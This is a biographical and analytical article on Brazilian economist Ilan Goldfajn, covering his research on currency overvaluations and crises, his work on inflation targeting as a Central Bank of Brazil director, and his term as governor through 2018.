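# Ilan Goldfajn: economist, central banker and president of the Inter-American Development Bank

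## Education, career outline and research on currency crises, to 2000

Ilan Goldfajn, a Brazilian economist born in Haifa, Israel, in 1966, has been president of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) since December 2022. He was governor of the Central Bank of Brazil from 2016 to 2019, headed a department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2022, and spent about thirteen years in Brazilian finance. He began as an academic, and his early research examined how currency crises build up and what a government can do once its currency has fallen.

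When Brazil's acting president nominated Goldfajn as governor in May 2016, the Senate's economic affairs committee had to review his record. Its rapporteur, Lira (2016), listed Goldfajn's degrees and his jobs up to that month.

| Dates | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Degree in economics, Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) |
| 1991 | Master's degree, Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) |
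| 1995 | Doctorate, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 1995–1996 | Teacher of economics, Brandeis University |
| October 1996 – January 1999 | Economist, IMF |
| February 1999 – September 2000 | Consultant to international organisations and banks; professor at PUC-Rio |
| September 2000 – July 2003 | Director of economic policy, Central Bank of Brazil |
| November 2003 – June 2006 | Partner and economist, Gávea Investimentos |
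| January 2007 – August 2008 | Partner, Ciano Investimentos |
| September 2008 – April 2009 | Economist, Ciano Assessoria Econômica |
| April 2009 – May 2016 | Chief economist and partner, Itaú Unibanco |
| June 2016 – February 2019 | Governor, Central Bank of Brazil |
| 2019–2021 | Chairman of the advisory board, Credit Suisse Brazil |
| 2022 | Director, Western Hemisphere Department, IMF |
| Since December 2022 | President, IDB |

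### Exchange rates, interest rates and two lenders

The *real exchange rate* is the price of a country's goods relative to foreign goods, measured in the same currency. Suppose a basket of goods costs 100 reais in Brazil and 100 dollars in the United States, and one real buys one dollar. If Brazilian prices rise by 20% while American prices and the exchange rate between the currencies do not change, the Brazilian basket costs 120 dollars and the real exchange rate has risen by 20%, which economists call a real appreciation. Calling the currency *overvalued* adds the judgement that its real exchange rate is above the level the economy can sustain.

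A *nominal devaluation* is a fall in the price of the currency itself. If the real drops to about 83 US cents, the Brazilian basket costs 100 dollars again. The same correction could happen without a devaluation if Brazilian prices rose more slowly than American ones for long enough. Goldfajn spent several years measuring how often corrections happen this second way.

Under *inflation targeting*, a central bank publishes a target for inflation and sets interest rates to meet it. It directly controls its policy rate, which in Brazil is called the Selic. Raising this rate makes borrowing more expensive, which restrains spending and prices. It also tends to draw money into the currency, though not always, as Goldfajn would show in his research. A government can instead fix, or peg, its currency to a stable foreign one and rely on the peg to hold prices down. Brazil floated its currency in January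 1999 and adopted inflation targeting later that year.

The IMF reviews its members' economies and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their policies. The IDB finances longer-term development in Latin America and the Caribbean, lending mainly to governments. Two affiliates, IDB Invest and IDB Lab, finance private companies and start-ups.

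### Training and first posts

Goldfajn explained his choices in a podcast interview, Leadership Matters' *Ilan Goldfajn*. He entered university at 16, liked both mathematics and history, and took economics as a compromise. His teachers at UFRJ had students read Adam Smith and John Maynard Keynes in the original and draw their own conclusions. He moved to PUC-Rio for his master's because economists there were advising the government on hyperinflation, while Brazil had hardly any growth. "I want to do policy," he remembered thinking. He wrote his master's thesis on monetary policy and liquidity, and credited one teacher, Dionisio Dias Carneiro, with making him look harder at evidence. He was recalling this some thirty years later, after he had gone into policy, and people tend to tidy such stories, but his early publications fit his account.

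Most of PUC-Rio's professors had foreign doctorates, and Goldfajn also applied to study abroad. Two MIT professors, Rudiger Dornbusch and Stanley Fischer, telephoned to recruit him. Dornbusch was an authority on exchange rates who advised several Latin American governments. Both men supervised Goldfajn's thesis, *On public debt and exchange rates* (1995), and he kept sending Fischer chapters after Fischer left for Washington. MIT's library lists the thesis under the Sloan School of Management, although Lira says the degree was in economics.

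He stayed in Boston to teach at Brandeis while his wife finished her own doctorate, then followed Fischer to the IMF. Fischer was by then the Fund's deputy managing director and had set up a research unit of five or six economists on the financial markets of developing countries. When the Asian crisis broke in 1997, the Fund drew staff from the unit and sent Goldfajn to Indonesia, where President Suharto was losing his hold on power and investors were pulling out their money. He was a junior member of the mission and, as he told it, learned mainly by watching others make decisions.

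Goldfajn's first chance to become a central banker fell through in early 1999. In the Leadership Matters interview he said that two of his former professors, Chico Lopes and Gustavo Franco, who had gone to the Central Bank of Brazil, offered him a job as one of its directors. He asked for a few days to talk it over with his wife. By the time he called back, Brazil had floated the real, the currency had fallen much further than expected, the government had dismissed the head of the bank, and the job was gone. Goldfajn had already decided to leave Washington, so he returned to PUC-Rio to teach and took consulting work for the IMF, the World Bank and the United Nations. In 2000 the bank's new governor, Arminio Fraga, made him another offer, and this one went through.

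### Four collapses and two critics

Mexico devalued the peso in December 1994, and investors fled within days. While at Brandeis, Goldfajn studied the crisis with Dornbusch and Rodrigo Valdés, who were both at MIT. Their paper *Currency Crises and Collapses* (1995) compares the Mexican crash with earlier ones in Chile (1982), Mexico (1982) and Finland (1992).

They described how a government's reasonable attempt to lower high inflation by pegging its currency can end in a crisis. Inflation falls, but wages and contracts still follow past inflation, so domestic prices keep rising faster than foreign ones and the real exchange rate appreciates. Exporters become less competitive and imports grow. Nobody has an urgent reason to act while foreign lenders finance the trade gap. Doubts about the peg raise domestic interest rates, which tempts banks and firms to borrow abroad in dollars. Then bad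 news stops the lending. The devaluation that follows makes dollar debts larger in local currency, and banks fail.

Chile fits the sequence closely. The government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar in June 1979, when inflation was above 30%, and kept the rules that tied wages to past inflation. By August 1981 the real exchange rate stood 59.5% above its average for 1970–80. In 1981 the current account deficit, roughly the amount by which a country's spending abroad exceeds its earnings there, reached 14.5% of national output. The first devaluation, in June 1982, was only 18%, but output fell by 14.1% that year. Mexico in 1994 had an added complication, because the government had kept lenders from leaving by replacing peso debt with short-term bonds linked to the dollar. The stock of these bonds rose from 3.3 billion pesos in 1993 to 75.1 billion in 1994, measured in 1990 pesos.

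Dornbusch and colleagues stressed that devaluation does not have to be a disaster. Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom also lost their pegs in 1992, after which their interest rates fell and growth resumed. They attributed the difference largely to the banking system, which a long overvaluation and high interest rates had ruined in Chile, Mexico and Finland but not in the other three countries.

The journal published the paper with comments from two economists, who both objected to the choice of cases. Sebastian Edwards had studied 87 devaluation crises between 1954 and 1975 and found that most followed large budget deficits, which governments had covered with easy credit. Chile in 1982 and Mexico in 1994 had no such deficits. Edwards considered them exceptions that nobody could have predicted from budgets and credit alone, and he gave more weight than the paper did to the surge of foreign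 capital that preceded them. He also disliked the paper's description of the real exchange rate as a policy variable. A government can set the nominal rate, but the effect on the real rate depends on how far prices follow.

Michael Bruno, a former governor of the Bank of Israel, was more critical, pointing out that the paper mentioned none of the pegs that had worked. Israel fixed its currency in 1985 and brought inflation down from 500% to below 20%. The shekel appreciated by about 40% in real terms by the end of 1988, without a major collapse. Poland and Czechoslovakia had also pegged their currencies and then adjusted them. He added that every collapse in the paper had come with a large external shock, such as the jump in world interest rates before 1982 or the loss of Finland's Soviet trade. He thought a peg was a sound way to begin fighting inflation, and that the hard part was deciding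 when to leave it.

In the discussion, Goldfajn conceded that a peg could be an important tool against inflation, "even though a peg cannot last forever", and cited Brazil, where inflation had dropped from 45% a month to 25% a year. The three authors were still worried about Brazil. Its real exchange rate had risen by 15% between June 1994 and July 1995, and they thought a real depreciation would be desirable within a year or so, though only as part of wider reforms. Brazil kept its peg until January 1999. The authors were right about the direction of the exchange rate, but their reasoning could not predict when a collapse would happen.

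Bruno's complaint about selection was the most serious one, because four collapses cannot show how often overvalued currencies collapse. An appendix with thirteen more episodes did not settle the matter. Christopher Sims, another participant in the discussion, noted that the paper did not make clear how its peaks and troughs were chosen.

### How overvaluations end

The next paper, Goldfajn and Valdés's *The Aftermath of Appreciations* (1996), addressed both complaints. They noted that a sample of crises cannot show how likely a crisis is after a currency has appreciated by 25%, so they collected every overvaluation they could find, however it ended, in monthly data for 93 countries from 1960 to 1994.

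They measured overvaluation against a normal level for each currency, which they estimated in two ways. The first method fitted a smooth time trend to each country's real exchange rate. The second predicted the rate from the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports, the size of government spending and the economy's openness to trade. An episode of overvaluation starts when the actual rate exceeds the estimate by a chosen threshold, such as 15% or 25%, and ends when the gap has shrunk to 5%. It must last more than two months, which excludes blips in the data. The trend method gives 173 episodes at the 15% threshold, 71 at 25% and 36 at 35%.

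Overvaluations built up more slowly than they unwound. In the 25% group under the trend method, they took an average of 26.8 months to peak and 11.1 months to reverse. Exchange rates were fixed for 79% of the time during the build-up, compared with 61% in the comparison population.

The main question was how much of the way back came from the currency and how much from prices. Goldfajn and Valdés measured this, from the peak of an episode to its end, with an index:

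S = 1 − (nominal depreciation ÷ real depreciation)

If a country's real exchange rate falls by 20% on the way back to normal and the currency itself loses 15%, lower inflation than abroad accounts for the other 5%, and S = 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. If the currency loses only 6%, S is 0.7. If it loses 30%, because inflation at home offsets a third of the devaluation, S is −0.5. An episode counted as successful when S was above 0.5, meaning that the currency's own fall accounted for less than half of the adjustment. The exact cut-off matters little, since most episodes were near one extreme or the other.

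| Overvaluation of at least | Successful, trend method | Successful, fundamentals method |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22.5% | 32.3% |
| 20% | 12.6% | 24.2% |
| 25% | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| 35% | 5.6% | 0% |

At the 25% threshold, about one episode in ten ended without devaluation accounting for most of the correction. Under the trend method, that means seven cases out of 71: two in Sri Lanka and one each in Paraguay, Nepal, Burundi, Ethiopia and Nigeria. As the paper notes, these are hardly typical, and in two of them the real exchange rate had not risen during the build-up; the estimated trend had fallen instead. At the 35% threshold, the trend method leaves two such cases out of 36 and the fundamentals method none out of 20.

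Goldfajn and Valdés also followed the episodes month by month. They calculated the chance of a collapse for countries whose overvaluation had already passed 15%, defining a collapse as a return to normal in which devaluation accounted for more than 95% of the correction. The chance of a collapse over the next 24 months was 36% when the overvaluation stood at 10% and 57% when it stood at 30%. Partial corrections were rare. From an overvaluation above 30%, a country had a 24% chance of being back to normal within six months, but only a 5% chance of being between 20% and 25%.

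These results answer Bruno in part. Some pegs do end quietly, but few do so after a large real appreciation, and the authors advised avoiding the appreciation in the first place. "Success" has a narrow meaning here, however, because the index shows only which price moved and does not measure whether anyone was hurt. A floating currency that slid gently back to normal would count as a failure. (Floating and flexible currencies do score worse, with 5.6% successful at the 25% threshold under the trend method.) So would the British devaluation of 1992, which Goldfajn and his co-authors had described as a relief. The measure also relies on hindsight. Each trend runs through the whole series up to 1994, so the overvaluation calculated for 1980 depends partly on what happened afterwards, and no finance minister could have worked it out at the time. The one-in-ten figure is therefore much more useful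 as a description of the past than as a forecast.

Goldfajn and Valdés (1999) worded their conclusion more mildly when they published *The Aftermath of Appreciations* in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In the 1996 version, the source of the percentages above, they had called it "very unlikely" that a country could undo a medium or large appreciation without a nominal devaluation. In 1999 they wrote that devaluations reversed such appreciations "in most cases".

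### Whether high interest rates rescue a currency

By 1999 Goldfajn had seen Indonesia's currency fall much further than the economy seemed to warrant. The IMF's critics were then disputing the usual remedy of raising interest rates. High rates reward investors for holding the currency, but they also weaken indebted companies and banks. If investors conclude that borrowers will default, higher rates may drive money out.

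*Does Monetary Policy Stabilize the Exchange Rate Following a Currency Crisis?* (1999), which Goldfajn wrote with the IMF economist Poonam Gupta, reversed the earlier method by looking for currencies that had become undervalued after a crisis, in 80 countries between 1980 and 1998. The real exchange rate of such a currency can return to normal because the currency gains value or because prices rise at home. They called the outcome a success when the currency's own rise accounted for more than half of the recovery, since that spares the country a burst of inflation. They defined money as tight when the real interest rate (the interest rate less inflation) was higher on average during the episode than in the 24 months before the crisis.

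They found 77 episodes in which the currency was undervalued by at least 15%. Of the episodes with tight monetary policy, 37% ended in success, compared with 26% of the others. The difference was in the expected direction, but they marked it as significant only at the 85% level, well below the customary 95%.

In the episodes that coincided with a banking crisis, the result was reversed, with a success rate of 29% under tight money and 45% under looser money. The critics would have predicted this, but it rests on very few observations. About 35 of the 77 episodes involved a banking crisis, and governments chose tight money in only a quarter of those, so two or three different outcomes would have changed the result. When Goldfajn and Gupta ran a regression on the monthly data, higher real interest rates went with a stronger currency whether or not the banks were in trouble. The two methods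 produce different results, and the paper gives no strong reason to prefer either.

The authors said they could not establish cause and effect. Governments that raise rates often introduce other reforms at the same time, and those reforms may explain the results. They argued that most of the likely distortions would make tight money look less effective than it was, but one distortion has the opposite effect. They calculated the real interest rate from actual inflation in the following month, so an episode with low inflation automatically shows a higher real rate. Low inflation also makes it more likely that the correction comes through the currency rather than prices, which is how they defined success. Some of the link between higher real rates and success would therefore appear even if interest rates had no effect.

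Evidence on defending a currency before it falls was no more favourable to high interest rates. According to Goldfajn and Gupta, Aart Kraay found in 1998 that central banks did not systematically raise rates during speculative attacks that failed, and that raising them did not lower the odds of a devaluation. They objected that Kraay had used official discount rates, which can miss a brief, steep rise in rates. Sweden's discount rate, for example, did not change in September 1992, when its central bank was charging 500%. The objection is fair, but it shows only that Kraay could have missed an effect. Together, the two studies offer modest support for tight money after a currency crash and none for using it to prevent one.

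Goldfajn's last work from PUC-Rio examined flexible exchange rates as the alternative to a peg. Goldfajn and Olivares (2001) wrote *Can Flexible Exchange Rates Still "Work" in Financially Open Economies?* for the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on international finance. When the paper came out in January 2001, Goldfajn had been at the central bank for four months, helping to manage a floating currency and an inflation target.

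## Central bank director, fund partner and bank economist, 2000-2016

Goldfajn joined the Central Bank of Brazil fifteen months after the government introduced inflation targeting by decree in June 1999. By then the National Monetary Council, which sets the targets, had chosen them for 1999, 2000 and 2001. At his Senate confirmation hearing as governor, he said he was proud to have taken part in the regime's *implantação* (Goldfajn, 2016, *Pronunciamento do Dr. Ilan Goldfajn na Sabatina do Senado Federal*). The Portuguese word can mean either launching a system or putting it into practice, and only the second meaning fits the dates. He helped run inflation targeting through its first crisis and work out what the bank should do when it could not meet its target.

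The director of economic policy sits on the bank's board and on Copom, the committee that sets the Selic interest rate. Valor Econômico's *Novo time do BC deve incluir academia e mercado* (2016) described the post as central to inflation targeting and said a series of academic specialists held it in the early years: Sérgio Werlang, then Goldfajn, Afonso Bevilaqua and Mário Mesquita. A rapporteur told the Federal Senate committee examining Goldfajn's nomination that, at 34, he would be the youngest director in the bank's history.

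### Two missed targets

The council sets its target for the IPCA, a consumer price index, with a tolerance band on either side. If inflation ends the year outside the band, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. Fraga wrote one about 2001. His successor, Henrique Meirelles, wrote the next two, about 2002 (Meirelles, 2003) and 2003 (Meirelles, 2004). The letters contain the following figures.

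| Year | Target and band | Bank's forecast the previous December | Inflation | Selic at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6% ± 2 | – | 6.0% | 15.75% |
| 2001 | 4% ± 2 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 19% |
| 2002 | 3.5% ± 2 | 3.7% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2003 | 4% ± 2.5 | 9.5% | 9.3% | 16.5% |

In 2001 the forecast failed mainly because the real fell. Argentina's crisis, a slowing world economy, the September attacks on the United States and electricity rationing in Brazil made investors wary of the country. The dollar rose from an average of R$1.96 in the last quarter of 2000 to a peak of R$2.84 in October 2001. Electricity prices rose 18%, twice what the bank had expected. Copom raised the Selic from 15.25% to 19% between March and July, then stopped. Fraga argued that bringing inflation within the band that year would have reduced output too much. Because interest rates take time to work, doing so could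 also have pushed inflation well below the target in 2002.

The next shock was much larger. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva led the polls for the presidential election of October 2002, and investors did not know whether he would keep President Fernando Henrique Cardoso's economic policies. Accounting scandals at American companies and the prospect of war in the Gulf made them even more cautious. Gross private lending from abroad fell from $12.4 billion in 2001 to $4.4 billion in 2002. The average price of a dollar rose from R$2.55 in the last quarter of 2001 to R$3.67 a year later.

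Copom had cut the Selic to 18% in July 2002, when the bank was forecasting inflation well below target for 2003, and kept it there through September. By the end of that month a dollar cost R$3.90. The committee called an extraordinary meeting on 14 October, raised the rate to 21%, and took it to 25% by December. The bank had expected prices to rise about 1.3% in the last quarter, but they rose 6.6%. In hindsight the July cut was badly timed, though private forecasters did not foresee the jump in inflation either, and their median forecast for the next twelve months stayed near 4.5% through September.

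Meirelles attributed 5.8 percentage points of the 12.5% inflation to the weaker currency. This figure depends on how much of the real's fall he assumed firms had passed on to their customers. For market prices in the last quarter he used a rate of 17%, rather than the historical average of 7%, because he argued that firms now expected the real to stay weak. At 7%, the currency's share would have been 4.4 points.

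### The handover to Lula

Lula took office in January 2003, and Goldfajn stayed for six months to help with the transition. In the interview with Leadership Matters, he recalled that after concluding the new government would act more responsibly than the markets feared, he discreetly told his colleagues, "these guys are not crazy". The bank's communications adviser later used the remark as the title of a book about the transition.

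The government's first decisions support his account. According to Agência Brasil's *Palocci* (2003), the new finance minister, Antônio Palocci, said on 13 January that the government would probably keep Cardoso's inflation targets and take longer to reach them. The government also assured the IMF that it was fully committed to inflation targeting and a floating currency. Social Watch, a network of civil society groups critical of Cardoso's legacy, thought markets had calmed only after Lula signalled that he accepted their demands and appointed a conservative economic team.

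Copom raised the Selic to 25.5% at its first meeting under Lula. *Folha de São Paulo* reported that Lula had resisted the increase until Meirelles warned him that inflation could get out of control. The bank denied that politics had played any part (Agência Brasil, *Central Bank note explains interest rate increase*, 2003). A month later Copom raised the rate to 26.5%. Goldfajn told Leadership Matters that he and his colleagues had "basically engineered Central Bank independence". That is true at most of how the bank worked in practice, and in 2016 he was still asking senators to strengthen its autonomy.

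### How 4% became 8.5%

With inflation at 12.5%, the bank could not plausibly promise 4% for 2003, or even the 6.5% at the top of the band. In his open letter of 21 January, Meirelles announced that it would aim for 8.5%. The bank had published its method for setting such an *adjusted target* in June 2002, under his predecessor, Fraga, and had compared its forecasts with an adjusted target throughout that year.

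The calculation starts from the council's target and adds two kinds of inflation that the bank is prepared to tolerate. The first comes from regulated prices, such as electricity tariffs and bus fares, which make up about 30% of the index. If they rise faster than other prices, the bank accepts the direct effect and tries to prevent further rounds of increases:

shock = (regulated-price inflation − target) × weight in the index − (inertia + exchange-rate effect)

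For 2003 the shock came to 1.7 points. The second is *inertia*, the inflation carried over from the previous year through contracts and habits that follow past prices. The bank put this at 4.2 points and decided to fight a third of it in 2003, which left 2.8:

4.0 + 1.7 + 2.8 = 8.5%

*Inflation Targeting in Emerging Market Economies* (Fraga, Goldfajn and Minella, 2004) explains why the exchange-rate effect is subtracted. Interest rates influence the currency, so a bank that automatically excused all inflation from a falling currency would also excuse inflation it could have prevented. The one-third share was a matter of judgement. In 2002 the bank had aimed to remove half of the inherited inertia, and applying the same rule for 2003 would have produced a target of 7.8%.

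Meirelles defended the slower path with simulations in which bringing inflation down to 8.5% was compatible with growth of 2.8%, while reaching 6.5% would shrink the economy by 1.6% and reaching 4% would shrink it by 7.3%. Inflation turned out to be 9.3%, and a year later the bank estimated growth at 0.3%. Both figures were worse than in the mildest scenario, so the simulations are a poor guide to how a faster path would have affected growth. In 2016 Goldfajn told senators that economists had repeatedly refuted the supposed dilemma between low inflation and growth, but he was talking about keeping inflation low, and the simulations were about bringing it down.

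The new target was still demanding. Central Banking's *Brazil targets inflation of 8.5 percent in 2003* noted that it was more than double the original goal but below the 11.19% that markets expected. Actual inflation ended up closer to the bank's target, partly because the real recovered from R$3.59 to the dollar in February to R$3.00 two months later. Defenders of tight money after a currency crash would hope for this outcome, but the new government's budget policy was also restoring confidence at the time.

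### The case for a flexible target

Goldfajn was still a director in April 2003 when he, Fraga and the central bank economist André Minella presented their paper on inflation targeting. They found that inflation missed the central target by 81% more in emerging economies than in developed ones. They argued that this was because central banks in emerging economies had a harder job, rather than because they were less committed to their targets.

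They illustrated it with a model in which a central bank lowers its inflation target by three points, but the public initially sees an 80% chance that it will go back on its word. Although these doubts fade fairly quickly, inflation is still 1.42 points above the new target after a year, and output has averaged 0.49% below potential. If people believed the bank completely, inflation would drop at once with no loss of output. In another simulation, the real exchange rate falls by 45%, roughly as Brazil's did in 2001–02. Inflation rises by about five points in the first year, even though output averages 6.8% below potential.

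The model shows that even a committed central bank can miss its target badly, but Fraga and colleagues needed other evidence that Brazil's bank was committed. They relied on estimates from *Inflation Targeting in Brazil* (Minella, Freitas and colleagues, 2003), which Goldfajn also co-wrote. When expected inflation rose one point above target, the bank eventually raised the Selic by between 2.1 and 5.7 points, depending on the version of the estimate. *Inflation Targeting in Brazil* also found that monthly inflation depended much less on the previous month's under inflation targeting, with the coefficient falling from 0.56 to 0.10. However, the equation treats the last three months of 2002 as a special case, and Meirelles later reported that inertia had risen in the crisis to its highest level since the regime began, so the gain in credibility held in calm periods but not in the crisis.

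The American economists Frederic Mishkin and Robert Hall commented on the paper. Mishkin called the adjusted target a textbook response to a shock, since a bank that stuck to an impossible 4% would have lost more credibility than one that openly changed its goal. Hall was also favourable but warned that the public might see the calculation as "a contrivance to hide bad performance". In the discussion he added that central banks should offer performance rather than excuses. Mark Gertler, one of the conference's editors, doubted that published targets could replace Fraga's personal reputation. Fraga had already left by then, and inflation continued to fall.

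The paper also proposed a change in IMF lending. The Fund usually limited a central bank's net domestic assets, roughly the money it creates through domestic lending. Fraga and colleagues objected that demand for money can rise for reasons unrelated to inflation, and the limit would then force the central bank to raise interest rates needlessly. Brazil, the first country to combine inflation targeting with an IMF programme, had agreed with the Fund to use twelve-month inflation as the test, reviewed every quarter.

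### Critics of high interest rates

The economist and former finance minister Luiz Carlos Bresser-Pereira objected to inflation targeting itself. In *O Desafio de Palocci* (2002), he wrote that the central bank had kept interest rates at "stratospheric" levels for more than ten years, which also raised the rate Brazil paid abroad. He thought the country had copied a foreign institution before it was ready, because the real was still overvalued when targeting began and was bound to fall, pushing inflation above the target. Goldfajn's own research on overvaluations supports the last step of this argument, although Brazil had already floated the real and let it drop before adopting a target. Goldfajn and his co-authors agreed that Brazilian institutions were weak, but saw a public target as a way to build the credibility the central bank lacked.

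The Centro de Estudos de Conjuntura e Política Econômica (2003), a research centre at the University of Campinas, blamed the adjusted targets for an excessively tight policy that had reduced growth to zero and made the public debt more expensive. It added that inflation had shown clear signs of falling in April, but that the bank had chosen to wait. Copom made its first cut, of half a point, on 18 June 2003, in a month when prices fell by 0.15%.

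Meirelles replied in his 2004 letter that forecasters in April still expected inflation of 12.5% for 2003 and 8% for 2004. He argued that an early cut could have revived the automatic indexing of prices and wages, and would not have helped growth even in the short run. He also noted that industrial output had fallen by at most 6% over five months, compared with 7% to 15% in the three previous downturns. The critics were right that the policy hurt the economy, but the delay from April to June explains little of the damage. The economy shrank in the first two quarters, and a cut in April would have come too late to prevent most of that. The rate increases between October and February, and the crisis that prompted them, explain more of it.

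In June 2003 the council raised the official target for 2004 to 5.5%, which the bank had already calculated as its adjusted target. Agência Brasil's *National Monetary Council adjusts inflation target* (2003) quoted Palocci as saying, "There is no adjusted target any more." A few days later Goldfajn presented his last inflation report. Agência Brasil's *Central Bank reduces inflation estimate for this year* (2003) reported that the bank now forecast 10.2% inflation for the year and that Goldfajn called 8.5% "ambitious". He also credited inflation targeting with helping Brazil through Argentina's collapse, the energy crisis and the election.

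### Gávea, Ciano and Itaú Unibanco

Goldfajn told Leadership Matters that his mentors had compared government to a revolving door. They said he would have one chance to get out, and after that his experience would make him too useful to let go. He helped the new government find replacements for the departing directors, some of them from PUC-Rio, and Bevilaqua took over his post.

In November 2003 he followed Fraga to the investment firm Gávea Investimentos as chief economist and a minor partner. He assessed the economies of Brazil and the other countries where the firm might invest. He was also responsible for risk, checking that Gávea measured its possible losses properly and kept them under control. The firm ran international funds as well as a Brazilian one, at a time when few Brazilians invested abroad through domestic institutions.

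In 2007 he became a founding partner of another investment firm, Ciano Investimentos, and later worked as an economist at Ciano Assessoria Econômica, an economic consultancy.

His longest job was at Itaú Unibanco, one of Brazil's largest banks, where he was chief economist and a partner for seven years from 2009. He forecast growth, inflation and interest rates for the bank's managers and clients, which included predicting the decisions of the committee on which he had once voted. The partnership also left him with Itaú shares, which senators questioned in 2016.

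Goldfajn liked how quickly private firms acted, with partners agreeing on something one day and starting on it the next, but he missed the scale of public policy. He said that he had never been able to save anything from a public salary, and that his savings from finance over those thirteen years made it easier to go back. On 17 May 2016, finance minister Henrique Meirelles, his last boss at the central bank, announced Goldfajn's return there (Lima, 2016, *Ilan Goldfajn appointed as Brazil Central Bank governor*).

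## Governor of the Central Bank of Brazil, 2016-2019

Michel Temer had been acting president for less than a week when his finance minister announced Goldfajn's nomination. The Senate had suspended President Dilma Rousseff but had not yet decided whether to remove her. *Ilan Goldfajn confirmed as new Brazil Central Bank governor* (Jungmann, 2016) reported that Lindbergh Farias, a senator from Rousseff's Workers' Party, criticised the interim government for changing the central bank's leadership before the impeachment was over. Aécio Neves, who supported Goldfajn, thought this was one of Temer's few nominations to command broad agreement.

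### The hearing and the Itaú shares

Goldfajn appeared before the economic affairs committee on 7 June. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2016), the main attack came from Vanessa Grazziotin of the Communist Party of Brazil. She said that he had a conflict of interest because he had been Itaú Unibanco's chief economist and had owned shares in the bank, and that he should not run the institution that supervised it.

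Goldfajn had first promised to sell his shares by the day he took office, then sold them before the hearing. Grazziotin welcomed this but did not think it solved the problem. Brazilian officials had to wait before joining a private company whose business they had overseen, but there was no general waiting period for moves in the other direction, and she had introduced a bill to create one. She pointed out that the law already barred people from running the two transport regulators if they had owned or managed a regulated company in the previous twelve months.

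Goldfajn replied that he had received the shares as part of his pay, as regulations required for bank staff, and that he no longer had ties to Itaú. The waiting period for departing officials was meant to stop them from taking confidential government information to a private employer. He saw no equivalent danger when someone moved from a private bank to the central bank, because the central bank could already demand any information it wanted from banks. A six-month wait would also leave a temporary governor in charge.

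Grazziotin answered that a banker could favour the banks without bringing any secrets, since he knew what they wanted. Another senator, Fernando Bezerra Coelho, said that the rule for transport regulators did not cover the central bank, and that Grazziotin's reading of the law would have invalidated the appointments of many earlier governors. His legal argument was stronger than hers. Goldfajn's reply dealt well with confidential information but hardly addressed the charge of sympathy for former colleagues, which he could answer only by how he treated the banks as governor.

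The Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 51, de 2016* (2016) shows that the committee approved him the same day by 19 votes to 8, and the full Senate by 56 to 13 with one abstention.

### From 10.7% to 2.95%

At the hearing, Lira noted that inflation was above 9% and the Selic was 14.25%. At Itaú, Goldfajn had forecast inflation of 6.9% for 2016 and 5% for 2017, with the Selic falling to 10% or lower by the end of 2017. Lira asked whether he would still defend such large cuts if they left inflation above the centre of the target, which was 4.5%. Goldfajn would not commit to a path for interest rates. In his opening statement, however, he had promised to aim for the centre, half a percentage point below his own forecast for 2017, and to use the tolerance band only for unexpected shocks.

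The figures below come from *Open Letter sent by the Governor of the Banco Central do Brasil* (Goldfajn, 2018), which he had to write about the year 2017, and *Trajetória da economia brasileira nos últimos anos* (Goldfajn, 2019), slides he showed shortly before leaving office.

| Year | Target and band | Inflation | Selic at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.5% ± 2 | 10.67% | 14.25% |
| 2016 | 4.5% ± 2 | 6.29% | 13.75% |
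| 2017 | 4.5% ± 1.5 | 2.95% | 7% |
| 2018 | 4.5% ± 1.5 | 3.75% | 6.5% |

Goldfajn told the senators that when a currency floats, inflation stays low because people trust the central bank to react if inflation strays from its target. Brazil's central bank had lost much of that trust. Regulated prices rose by 18% in 2015, with large increases for petrol and electricity, and the real fell. Forecasters concluded that inflation would stay high for years. By February 2016 their median forecast for 2017 had reached 6%, and they still expected 5% in 2019 and 2020. Such expectations can help to raise inflation, because companies that expect their costs to keep rising increase their own prices in advance.

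The bank first left the Selic at 14.25% until October 2016, during a recession. By then, expected inflation for 2017 had fallen from 6% to 5%, which raised the real interest rate from about 8.25% to about 9.25%. Goldfajn also tried to make the bank's statements short and direct, and to be open about what it did not know. In his farewell speech, *Discurso de Ilan Goldfajn na cerimônia de transmissão do cargo de Presidente* (Goldfajn, 2019), he said this had helped to bring expectations into line with the targets.

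Copom then cut the Selic by 0.25 points in both October and November. In January 2017 forecasters still expected inflation of 4.8% for the year, but the bank's projection had fallen to 4.4%, and the committee began cutting by 0.75 points. It cut by a full point four times between April and September. By December the Selic was at 7%, the lowest in its history. Forecasters in January had expected it to end the year at 10.25%.

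### What brought inflation down

Inflation had peaked at 10.71% in January 2016, five months before Goldfajn took office, and forecasts for 2017 had stopped rising in February. Part of the improvement therefore began before his term, and much of the rest coincided with a change of government.

The prices that slowed most were ones that interest rates hardly affect. Inflation fell 7.7 percentage points between 2015 and 2017. The central bank's published figures imply that regulated prices made up about 24% of the index and food eaten at home about 17%. Growth in regulated prices slowed from 18.1% in 2015 to 8% in 2017, which lowered inflation by about 2.4 points. Food prices rose 12.9% in 2015 and fell 4.9% in 2017, which lowered it by another 3 points. Together, these two categories account for about 70% of the fall in inflation.

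This calculation understates the effect of policy in one respect, because the shocks of 2015 could have set off further rounds of price increases but did not. Services inflation had been above 8% in most years from 2011 to 2015, and it fell to 4.5% in 2017. The Brazilian Report, a news site, argued that the harvest alone could not explain such a large fall in inflation. The figures support this argument, since inflation excluding food eaten at home still fell from 10.25% to 4.54%.

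Goldfajn called the recession one of the worst in the country's history. By the time of the hearing, investment had fallen for ten quarters in a row and 11 million people were out of work. A recession can slow inflation whatever a central bank promises, because companies with few customers find it hard to raise prices. But the slump did not lower inflation by itself, since service prices rose by 8.1% in 2015 while the economy shrank by 3.8%. This suggests that monetary policy helped lower inflation, though a recession also takes time to slow prices.

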